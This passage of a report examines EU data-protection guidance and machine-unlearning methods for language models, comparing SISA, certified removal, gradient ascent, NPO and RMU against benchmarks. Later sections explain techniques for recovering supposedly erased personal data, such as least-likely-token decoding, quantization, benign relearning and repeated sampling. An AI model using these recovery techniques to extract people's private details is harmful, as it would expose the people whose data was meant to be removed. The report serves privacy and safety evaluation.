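- before collection, set precise criteria and exclude sites likely to contain sensitive data;
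- after collection, delete sensitive data from the datasets as soon as it finds any, or when someone makes a plausible request;
- during development, test the model against extraction and add output filters;
- after development, monitor the outputs and quickly block any sensitive data that appears.

In the longer term, the developer should also consider unlearning. If future methods "can guarantee deletion of specific data from a model", they may replace output filters or retraining. A guarantee is a high standard, and whether current methods come close to it is covered in later sections.

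Paragraph 74 is also limited to special categories of data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. Its request that developers consider unlearning therefore does not apply to ordinary phone numbers or home addresses, although many extraction studies recover such contact details.

Paragraph 60 is more relevant to other personal data. It lists the difficulty of deleting data from a trained model among the main consequences of scraping for the people whose data is collected. Developers who rely on legitimate interests have to weigh such consequences, and more serious consequences make the training harder to justify. The difficulty of deletion therefore counts against the developer and is not an excuse.

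But a developer can improve the balance with safeguards. In one of the draft's examples, a company uses only freely accessible text that people clearly chose to make public, respects copyright and limits memorisation, so it can generally rely on legitimate interests. In the other, a company cannot rely on legitimate interests because it scrapes voice recordings for a voice generator without any safeguards.

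### Do the duties match the problem?

Privacy World, a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, argues that the duties the EDPB sets for developers do not fit what the EDPB admits about the technology. A filter stops the data from showing but leaves it in the weights. If such measures can justify the training, developers get credit under the test for their effort rather than for reducing the effect on people. The blog also rejects the comparison with search engines, because Google can remove a link for one person, who can check that it is gone, while a developer cannot remove one person's data from a model.

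The criticism is right about the weights but overstated about filters, which do reduce the interference with people's rights. A woman is better off if ChatGPT stops telling strangers about her depression. The search engine comparison is also closer than the blog suggests, because the Court of Justice accepted the removal of links from search results, which makes information harder to find but leaves the original page online.

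The stronger objection is that a person can't try every question that might lead a chatbot to mention her, whereas she can search for her own name to see whether a search engine has removed a link. Anyone can run a published model without the filter, so for these models the measures the EDPB asks for during training matter much more than those it asks for afterwards.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) suggests that, before training, developers use synthetic data where they can, exclude websites that object to scraping, filter out phone numbers and similar details by their format, and remove duplicate text. They could also keep an opt-out list that people can join before collection begins. The main argument for acting this early is that an inspector can search a dataset for a name or run a filter on a sample of it, and a developer can delete a page from it in the ordinary sense, but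 they can't do these things with a model's weights.

Privacy World points out that a developer that crawls the web without restrictions cannot set exact rules for what to exclude, because it doesn't know what it will collect. The blog concludes that compliance will show that developers were diligent more than it will prove that they reduced harm. That is a fair description of untargeted crawling, but a developer can choose to crawl less. The Canadian regulators recommended that OpenAI do so by no longer collecting from social media and forums. OpenAI chose to mask identifiers instead, and the federal regulator accepted that.

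## How can the influence of particular data be removed from a trained model?

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it could not untrain its models, and the EDPB's draft guidelines anticipate methods that can guarantee deletion. Such methods already exist, but they work best for small or simple models, or for models that developers trained in a special way from the start. The developer of a large language model can retrain it at great expense or use cheaper methods that don't guarantee deletion. Either way, someone must first decide which data to remove, and this is often difficult when the data is about a person.

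### Exact unlearning and the cost of retraining

Researchers call the data to be removed the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. The obvious way to remove the forget set's influence is to train a new model on the retain set alone. Other methods count as exact unlearning only if they produce the same result as this retraining.

"The same result" needs a careful definition, because training is partly random. The starting weights and the order of the batches vary, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare probability distributions. If D is the full training set, F the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure, then U is exact when

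U(A(D)) has the same distribution as A(D without F)

In other words, training on everything and then unlearning F is exactly as likely to produce any given set of weights as training on everything except F.

Nobody can confirm exact unlearning by inspecting the weights alone, because models trained on the same data can have different weights and, in principle, models trained on different data can have the same weights. The evidence has to come from the procedure, so a hospital that wanted to convince a patient that it had removed the influence of her data would need to show her how it produced the new model.

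Retraining a large language model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text would cost roughly $9 million, at $2 per chip-hour. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, which comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations for this model. If one specialised chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the job takes 4.4 million chip-hours. A developer that retrained every month, to meet the GDPR's usual one-month deadline for answering requests, would spend more than $100 million a year on this model alone. It would also have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing that follow pretraining.

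Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that retraining is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. They add that developers could handle requests in batches but might still have to retrain many times.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues make exact unlearning cheaper by limiting in advance how far each record's influence can spread. Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

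1. Split the training records at random into groups called shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. These models never exchange weights or gradients, so a record can influence only one of them.
3. Divide each shard into slices. Train on the first slice and save the weights, then add the second slice, continue training and save again, and so on.
4. To make a prediction, run all the models and take a majority vote.
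5. To delete a record, find its shard and slice, go back to the weights saved just before that slice was added, and train onwards without the record.

Suppose a company splits a million records into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains a separate model on each. To delete one record, it retrains one model on the other 49,999 records in that shard, which takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining on all the records. Slicing reduces that work by up to a third on average, because the retraining can start partway through.

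The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If the company receives 20 requests for random records and handles them together, each request has a 19 in 20 chance of missing any particular shard. The expected number of shards it must retrain is

20 × (1 − (19/20)^20) ≈ 12.8

Without slicing, that means training on about 641,000 records, which is 64% of the work of full retraining. With 60 requests, the company would have to retrain about 19 of the 20 shards. Handling 20 requests one at a time would take more work than handling them together, because retraining a shard 20 times takes as much work as one full retraining.

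With more shards, each deletion would take less computation, but each model would learn from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards and 50 slices in their main tests. Removing 8 records from a dataset of shopping histories was 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and removing 18 from a set of house-number photographs was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder task with 1,000 categories of photographs, removing 39 records was only 1.36 times as fast as retraining, and the share of photographs whose correct category was among the model's five best guesses fell by more than 19 percentage points.

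Starting from a model that someone else has pretrained on public data can avoid most of that loss. In a test of this approach with 10 shards, accuracy on another image task fell by only about four points. But SISA can then remove the influence of only the fine-tuning data, not the public data.

SISA is hard to use for large language models. Bogen and colleagues point out that it must be built into training from the start, so Meta cannot apply it to a finished model such as Llama 3 405B. It would also need a lot of storage. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, a developer would save 1,000 sets of weights, which would take up 140 terabytes if each set had 70 billion weights at two bytes each. Modular designs, covered in a later section, are meant to avoid some of these problems.

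Web data causes a further problem because pages about one person can end up in many shards. If a woman appears on 20 web pages and these are distributed randomly among the 20 shards, about 13 shards would contain data about her. The developer could put all the pages about her into one shard, but only if it knew before training which pages those were.

### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues relax the definition slightly in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019). The unlearned model need not have exactly the same distribution as a retrained one, as long as the two are provably hard to tell apart. A method provides (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every set T of possible models,

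P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in T) + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The number ε limits how much more likely any outcome can be under one procedure than the other, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. With both at zero, this is exact unlearning. With ε = 0.1, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier, apart from the allowance. Guo and colleagues often used ε = 1, which permits a factor of about 2.7, and a δ of one in 10,000.

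Even if the unlearned weights are close to the retrained ones, they can still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a model in which one weight is zero unless a particular record was in the training data. If an unlearning method shrinks this weight almost to zero, anyone who sees that it isn't exactly zero knows the record was there.

Their method therefore combines a correction with random noise. The correction is a single step:

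new weights = old weights + H⁻¹ · Δ

Here Δ is the gradient of the deleted record's share of the loss, and H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss on the remaining records curves around the old weights. Together they estimate where training would have ended without the record. For the simplest kind of regression the estimate is exact, like subtracting one patient from the clinic's average. For other simple models it leaves a small error, which the developer hides by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. These errors add up over many deletions, and once their total could exceed what the random term can hide, the developer has to retrain.

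For a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, removal took 0.04 seconds and retraining took 15.6 seconds. On a task with photographs of scenes, the developers could remove more than 10,000 images before having to retrain, but the noise and other settings this required reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. The digits that needed the largest corrections were oddly shaped, which is consistent with Feldman's result on memorising unusual examples.

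The guarantee depends on the shape of the loss. For the linear models that Guo and colleagues studied, the loss has a single lowest point, and deleting a record moves that point a short distance, which they can bound. A neural network's loss has many low points, and leaving out one record early in training could lead to a different one. The matrix H is also far too large for such a network, because its number of entries is the square of the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10^19 entries.

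A developer can get around this by freezing most of the network. The hospital could take a speech model trained on public recordings, keep its weights fixed, and train only a final linear layer on its own patients' data. It could then certify the removal of a patient's data within seconds, but not the removal of data from anyone in the public recordings.

Researchers have tried to extend certificates to whole neural networks. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that some earlier attempts relied on assumptions that effectively exclude modern networks. *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes newer methods that approximate the correction step or fine-tune the model with added noise. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adapts the amount of noise to the record being removed, so one hard-to-remove record doesn't set the noise level for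 all of them. When training is noisy, however, its full guarantee covers only ridge regression, a simple linear method. The paper identifies non-linear training as the main obstacle to extending such guarantees to deep models.

### Approximate methods for language models

Approximate methods train the finished language model a little further with a loss designed to undo what it learned. In the formulas below, p(text) is the probability the model gives to a piece of text. Ordinary training minimises −log p(text), which makes the text more likely.

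**Gradient ascent** reverses this for the forget set. It minimises

log p(forget text)

so each step changes the weights to make that text less likely. But this loss has no lower limit. It keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, so the weights keep moving long after the model has stopped producing the text. The method also makes ordinary words such as "was" and "the" less likely wherever they occur in the forget set, which can ruin the model's general use of language.

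**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage:

log p(forget text) − λ · log p(retain text)

A larger λ protects more of what the model should keep, but makes forgetting harder. The first term still has no lower limit.

**Negative preference optimisation**, or NPO, slows down as it succeeds. *TULIP* (2026) describes how it treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and makes them less likely relative to a frozen copy of the original model. If p₀ is the probability given by that copy, the loss is

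(2/β) · log(1 + (p(forget text) / p₀(forget text))^β)

At the start, the two probabilities are equal and each step is as strong as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, the steps are about 18% as strong. Developers usually add the retain term used in gradient difference. A simplified version, SimNPO, does not use the frozen copy.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning**, or RMU, targets the numbers that the model computes partway through processing a text. If h is the list of these numbers at a chosen layer, and h₀ the corresponding list in the original model, RMU minimises

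‖h(forget text) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here u is a random direction and c sets how far to push along it. The first term changes the weights so that text from the forget set produces meaningless numbers, which the later layers can't use properly. The second term keeps the numbers for other text close to what they were. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) applies RMU at layer 7 with c = 20, and tries six values of α between 20 and 300 to find a good balance between the two terms.

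Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how much each such method changed the sensitivity of a model's weights to different kinds of text. They used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons or attack computers. They also tested how far accuracy fell on these questions and on related harmless ones, such as college biology. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

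| Method | Change for hazardous text | Change for related harmless text | Change for general text | Accuracy lost on hazardous questions | Accuracy lost on related harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 55.1% | 57.4% |
| Gradient difference | 2.8% | 4.7% | 11.4% | 55.1% | 59.0% |
| NPO | 6.1% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 48.4% | 27.9% |

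Gradient ascent and gradient difference affected general text most, so they damaged the whole model. NPO mostly spared general text but changed the model more for harmless biology and computing than for the hazardous material. Of the 12 methods tested on this model, only RMU had its largest effect on the hazardous material, and the model still lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on related questions. Some of these figures have wide margins of error. The pattern also depends on the model, since RMU barely changed the larger Qwen3-32B. The measurements show where a method changed the model, but not whether it removed the knowledge.

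### From Harry Potter to today's benchmarks

Eldan and Russinovich made unlearning in language models widely known with *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). They first trained a copy of Llama 2 7B further on the Harry Potter books. They compared its predictions with the original's to identify words specific to the books, and replaced names and invented terms with generic ones. They then fine-tuned the original model on the resulting generic predictions, so that it would continue a sentence about Harry as if he were any other boy. This took about one hour on a single chip, compared with more than 184,000 chip-hours for pretraining. But they had no version of Llama 2 trained without Harry Potter, so they couldn't check how close they had come to exact unlearning.

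TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, makes that comparison possible. It consists of questions and answers about the lives and books of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on this material, then try to make it forget some of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere, and it takes little compute to train a second model without the ones to be forgotten. In the hardest standard version, the model must forget 400 question-answer pairs, a tenth of the total.

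*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, scoring each from 0 to 1. The model retrained without the forget set scored only 0.31 for forgetting, because a model can guess some answers about authors who weren't in its training data. SimNPO came closest to the retrained model, with 0.32, and preserved all of its model's general usefulness. Gradient difference scored 0.97, a sign that it went too far. A model that does unusually badly on questions about one person can reveal that someone tried to remove that person's data. Gradient difference therefore scored almost zero for privacy, while SimNPO scored 0.63 and the retrained model 1.00.

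Newer methods are more precise about what they remove. In the sentence "She was born in Lyon in 1962", only a few words carry information about the person. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) describes ATWU, a method that learns during unlearning which tokens to target. ATWU gives a token less weight if making it less likely would also damage the model's performance on the retain set.

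The table compares ATWU with earlier methods on TOFU and on RWKU, a benchmark that tests forgetting of real public figures. "Forgotten" is the percentage fall in the model's score on the forget set, including when questions are reworded, and "lost" is the percentage fall on the retain set. MMLU is a broad exam of general knowledge, and the original model in the TOFU test scored 66.6% on it.

| Method | TOFU: forgotten | TOFU: lost | MMLU after TOFU | RWKU: forgotten | RWKU: lost |
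|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 39.7% | 17.3% | 66.1% | 81.9% | 36.7% |
| NPO | 48.0% | 5.0% | 66.2% | 47.6% | 39.1% |
| SimNPO | 69.3% | 6.5% | 65.8% | 51.8% | 29.7% |
| RMU | 87.2% | 1.3% | 65.3% | – | – |
| JensUn | 98.0% | 9.6% | 65.3% | 85.4% | 36.1% |
| ATWU | 95.2% | 3.5% | 66.5% | 81.4% | 22.7% |

JensUn, a method from 2025, removed the most in both tests, but on TOFU it made the model's writing very repetitive. ATWU had the best balance, but the model's score on the retain set still fell by more than a fifth when ATWU was used to remove ten real people. The two tests used different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but real people are probably harder to remove because what a model has learned about them is connected to so much else.

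Successful forgetting depends on the loss function as well as on the choice of tokens to target. In a test on a smaller model, Yüce and colleagues gave gradient ascent a perfect list of the tokens to forget, but it scored only 39.5 out of 100 for balancing forgetting against damage. With the same list, a loss that shrinks as the text becomes unlikely scored 86.2.

Results also depend heavily on the settings. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) tested several methods on WMDP's biology questions. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all reduced accuracy from 63.6% to about 25%, the level of random guessing, but they also reduced MMLU scores from 57.7% to between 23% and 27%. The paper's own method, NSRU, reached 27.3% on the biology questions and kept an MMLU score of 56.5%. RMU's low MMLU score here conflicts with the results of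 Ataee and Triantafillou, who found that it barely affected general text. Yüce and colleagues found that RMU beat several newer methods once they had tuned it properly. A supervisory authority would therefore learn little from knowing which method a developer had used, and would need test results for the actual model.

These benchmarks also differ from an ordinary erasure request. WMDP covers a field of knowledge, and RWKU uses famous people. MUSE, another common benchmark, uses news articles and the Harry Potter books, as described in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026). A private individual may appear in only a handful of documents, and ATWU's advantage was smaller on the smallest TOFU forget sets, which gave it less to learn from.

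### Choosing what to remove

A benchmark supplies the forget set, the training examples whose influence should be removed, but a developer that receives an erasure request may have only a name and a few links. Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, from unlearning a concept. A person who requests erasure is asking for particular data to be removed, but she will probably judge the result by what information about her the model can still produce.

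Bogen and colleagues argue that people use the word "unlearning" both for removal, which ends certain data's influence on the weights, and for output suppression, which keeps certain content out of the model's outputs. They count retraining, SISA, and approximations that come with a proof as removal. Methods such as gradient ascent and RMU count as suppression in this scheme, even though they change the weights, because they make outputs less likely without guaranteeing that the data's influence is gone.

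Removing data's influence from a model does not guarantee that it stops producing similar content, or vice versa. A filter can hide a fact that is still in the weights, and a model can produce content that resembles data it never saw. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw him recognisably because it learned from people's personal photographs that show him.

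The erasure request from the woman who wrote about her depression on a public forum is a good test of this argument. Suppose she is a nurse, and a developer's training data contains:

- her original post, under her own name;
- three replies that quote it;
- a copy of the discussion on another site, without the names;
- a local newspaper article that names her and the clinic where she works;
- a colleague's blog post about "a nurse on our ward" who wrote openly about her depression.

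If the forget set is only her original post, the developer can satisfy the definition of exact unlearning by retraining without it, but the model can still learn the same facts from the replies. Searching for her name would find the newspaper article and the replies that name her, but not the anonymous copy or the blog post. Someone would have to read those and recognise her.

The right to erasure extends beyond her post to any personal data concerning her, whoever wrote it, so the blog post could also be included if readers can identify her. The newspaper might rely on the exception for freedom of expression, though it is less clear that the developer could. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem with photographs. A request to remove someone's pictures could cover only portraits, or also family photographs and pictures with that person in the background. A broad forget set protects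 her better but also removes material about other people.

Suppose the developer finds everything and retrains. A user who knows the nurse then tells the chatbot that she has been on leave for two months, sleeps badly and has started taking a particular antidepressant, and asks what is wrong with her. The model can answer correctly by combining these details with general medical knowledge. No forget set would prevent this unless it covered much of what the model has learned about depression. The answer doesn't depend on any record of her, but it is still a statement about her health, so suppression is the more useful remedy. For example, the developer could have the chatbot refuse to guess named people's diagnoses.

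Suppression has its own drawback, because the developer needs to keep her name on a blocklist so that the filter can recognise it. Bogen and colleagues point out that an operator may have to retain information to stop a system from revealing it.

Their distinction therefore holds, and the right remedy depends on why she asked. If she objects to a company using her post without permission, only removal addresses her objection. If she worries that her manager will ask ChatGPT about her, a filter helps sooner and may help more. Neither remedy controls what people do with a model's outputs.

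The gap between removal and suppression is wider for some people than for others. Bogen and colleagues note that a model could generate a deleted phone number by chance, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. But if seven digits are unknown, a random guess has a one in ten million chance of being right. For an arbitrary detail about a private person, removing every document that contains it would come very close to keeping it out of the model's outputs. Removal would work much less well for a famous person, or for an illness that a user can describe in the prompt.

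## Does unlearning remove information or only hide it?

Approximate unlearning can stop a language model from stating a fact while leaving enough of it in the weights for someone to recover it. Researchers have found this with gradient difference, NPO, RMU and most other common methods. But some early studies overstated how much remained, because a model can also guess an answer or learn it during the test.

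### How a model can hold a fact it doesn't state

A language model is made of layers. Each layer processes the output of the one before, and the last produces the probabilities for the next token. If the early layers hold someone's birth year, changing the later layers can keep it out of the answer without removing it from the model.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) deliberately built a model that hid information without removing it. They fine-tuned only the first half of its layers on invented people's birthdays until it answered 98% correctly, then applied gradient difference, an unlearning method, to only the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35%, although the first half, where the model had learned them, had not changed. After brief training on some of these birthdays, the model got 83% of the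 others right.

Deeb and Roger also define what real removal would mean. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning had removed that fact, the final weights would look no different had the right answer been 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ the original weights, U the unlearning procedure, and I the mutual information, which measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition suits facts that nobody could guess, which include most phone numbers and dates of birth.

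### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

Nobody can calculate that quantity for a large language model, so researchers try to recover the answers instead. A recovered answer is evidence of hidden information only if the model could not have guessed it or learned it from the test. The best check is to run the same test on a model that never saw the data and see how quickly it learns.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, did this with small models of 100 million weights. They trained one model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, and treated Korean as the ability to be unlearned. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically, and trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the same outputs. When they trained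 all three on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two.

The bilingual model's outputs matched those of a model trained without the unwanted data, which is the goal of most unlearning methods. But it still had a head start in Korean, which a benchmark that compares only outputs would have missed. Korean is a broad ability, though, so the experiment doesn't establish that a single phone number would survive in the same way.

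The same comparison can also favour unlearning. *UNO* (2025) trained image generators for 50 steps on 20 examples of what they were supposed to have forgotten. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model then produced fewer of the forgotten images than a model retrained without them, but with photographs of celebrities, every one produced more.

### Training on related facts

In their main test, Deeb and Roger divided facts into five groups of 157 questions. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five, then trained it on four and tested it on the fifth. Because the facts were largely independent, the model could not learn the fifth group's answers from the other four. Training on those four could only undo a general tendency to withhold the answers.

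The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions on many subjects, and hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and allowed each method to reduce accuracy on other material by at most 5%. After the same extra training, the unlearned model's score on the fifth group was at least 88% of the original model's score for everything learned in pretraining. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, they could still recover most of the event years.

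The result was different for invented birthdays that the model had learned only in fine-tuning. For comparison, Deeb and Roger gave the same extra training to a model that had never seen the birthdays. It scored at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the unlearned model recovered less than 35% of the original's score, so it did little better than the model that had never seen the birthdays. It recovered much more after RMU.

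This result comes from only one dataset, but it suggests that a company that fine-tuned a model on its customers' emails is more likely to be able to remove one customer's emails than a developer is to remove a web page used in pretraining. It also suggests that benchmarks like TOFU, which first fine-tune a model on invented authors, make unlearning look more reliable than it is for web data.

This test used multiple-choice questions. Picking the right year from four is much easier than producing an unknown phone number, so a recovery rate of 88% doesn't mean an attacker could extract 88% of the personal details a model once held.

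### Picking the least likely answer

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* instead asked a model for complete details. The researchers invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and fine-tuned the model to memorise these details. They then applied five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, to some of them.

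After one version of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. The researchers used the model's output probabilities to pick the least likely letter or digit at each step, which recovered up to 97% of the postcodes.

It works because gradient ascent makes the correct character less likely and leaves the alternatives largely alone. Suppose a model gives nine of the ten digits a probability of about 11% each and the tenth almost zero. Anyone who knows how the developer unlearned the data can tell that the tenth is probably correct. The model had learned these details in fine-tuning, so the favourable result for invented birthdays does not hold in every test.

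### Brief relearning

A small amount of training on harmless text can also restore unlearned facts. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then trained it on questions that mentioned only one of an author's books, and asked the model for another. After unlearning, the model had given the title "Le Petit Sultan" as "Tensor Law", but the extra training restored the right title. The method worked in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning, and less often after more extensive unlearning.

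In another experiment, a Llama 2 model began to give Hermione Granger's name again after being trained on Harry Potter excerpts that never mentioned her.

Recovery also depended on how often the original data had repeated the information. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together, made it unlearn the lists, and then retrained it on text that ended with "Anthony". After 17 steps of retraining, "Mark" came back in every test if the pair had appeared seven times, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. The experiment is artificial, but it suggests that a private detail from a single web page may be harder to recover than a famous name.

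Researchers have since disagreed about which text restores an unlearned fact. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for such tests, found that text on the same subject worked best, but almost any text helped a little. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that much of this difference came from unequal amounts of training. When they gave each kind of text the same number of training steps and recorded the best result, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, even meaningless filler text worked about as well.

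Yoon and colleagues argue that sentence structure matters more than subject when later training restores forgotten information. After making Llama 2 7B forget ten TOFU authors, they trained it either on other facts about those authors or on questions about different authors' full names. The second set used the same phrasing as the forgotten data, and it consistently brought back more of the forgotten names.

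The forgotten names came back because unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" and had done less to the names that followed. Training on other names restored the phrase, and the forgotten names returned with it. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps, and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

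Recovery may therefore happen by accident. A retailer that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own customer records could restore details of another company's customers if the records have the same format. A provider that screens fine-tuning data for names or topics would probably not notice.

### Rounding the weights

People often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, a method called quantization. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for many laptops. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that quantization can undo unlearning.

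With N bits, the gap between neighbouring values is

Δ = largest absolute weight / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 200, the gap between adjacent rounded values is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 32. At 4 bits, both round to 25 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 31.3, so most of the change survives. Unlearning methods make small changes to avoid damaging the rest of the model.

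Zhang and colleagues tested this with the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. On average, methods that tried to protect the model's other abilities left 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after the model was quantized to 4 bits. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of Harry Potter passages matched the books, on a scale from 0 to 100. The "output penalty" keeps a model's outputs on other text close to those of the original model.

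| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with output penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with output penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The retrained model scored only 13.6 at 4 bits, so most of the recovered text must have come from the unlearned weights. The evidence from the news articles is weaker, because the retrained model, which had never seen them, scored 18.5 at 4 bits, more than half the original's 34.2.

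Later studies found limits to this result. Rounding recovered very little of the invented postcodes and insurance numbers. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes a method that scored 0.9 on Harry Potter and 5.8 on the news articles at 4 bits, below the retrained model on both. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its method also withstood rounding, though the model lost some general usefulness at 4 bits. A developer can therefore prevent this failure, but has to test for it.

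### Asking many times

Most benchmarks check only the model's most likely answer. Chatbots usually choose among likely words at random, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used TOFU and Llama 3.2 1B to estimate how often at least one of up to 128 answers contained the forgotten fact.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
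|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail, but the retrained model, which was never trained on the authors, also answered 62.2% of the questions correctly within 128 attempts, presumably by guessing things like an author's field. NPO's 74.5% is only about 12 points above the retrained model's score, and BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, scored below the retrained model.

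Names are better evidence than fields of study that a model still holds information after unlearning. In one example, the retrained model named the wrong author even in the most revealing of 128 answers, while the NPO model eventually gave the right name, Moshe Ben-David.

RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and expands the forget set with those that leak information. It preserved the model's knowledge of other authors, but the resulting model scored suspiciously far below the retrained one.

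### Supplying the information in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that even exact unlearning can't keep a model from using information that a user puts back. If a developer removes everything about tigers, a user can still explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers from what it knows about cats and stripes. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the model's knowledge of cats and stripes too, and with it much of what the model knows about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters.

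They support their argument with no experiments, and they exclude privacy from it. The exclusion makes sense for arbitrary personal details, because a user who types in someone's phone number already has the number. The argument applies better to inferences, such as the chatbot's guess about the nurse's depression.

### Methods that resist relearning

Some researchers have responded by designing unlearning methods to withstand further training. One approach, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights at which small changes hardly affect the outputs. Another, RepNoise, adds noise to the numbers the model computes for unwanted text. Lee and colleagues found that both lost much of their effect under longer training. Deeb and Roger tried many training settings on a RepNoise model and recovered as much as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

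Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why further training can undo unlearning. The numbers inside a model vary a lot in some directions and only slightly in others. Most unlearning methods change the dominant directions, and further training easily reverses those changes. Xiao and colleagues target the minor directions instead, and report much better resistance to relearning on three datasets.

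Newer methods have mixed results. *BLADE* (2026) did far better than older methods on ordinary TOFU questions, but both it and PDU, another recent method, got worse after one round of training on the forget set. That test is hard to interpret without a comparison to a model that never saw TOFU's fictional authors, because the training text contained the answers.

### Distilling into a fresh model

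Lee and colleagues' work suggests a different defence based on distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate another's outputs. Their student started with random weights and learned to imitate the English-only model without gaining a hidden advantage in learning Korean. A developer could apply an ordinary unlearning method and then distil the result into a student with random weights, which would copy the new behaviour but not the old weights.

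Distillation after unlearning made Korean much slower to relearn, and a second experiment found the same for multiplication and division. In some cases the student learned about as slowly as a model that had never seen the data. Distillation worked less well when the initial unlearning had gone badly. For example, RMU had left a poor balance between what the arithmetic model kept and what it lost, and distillation could not repair that.

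Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model only partly before distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

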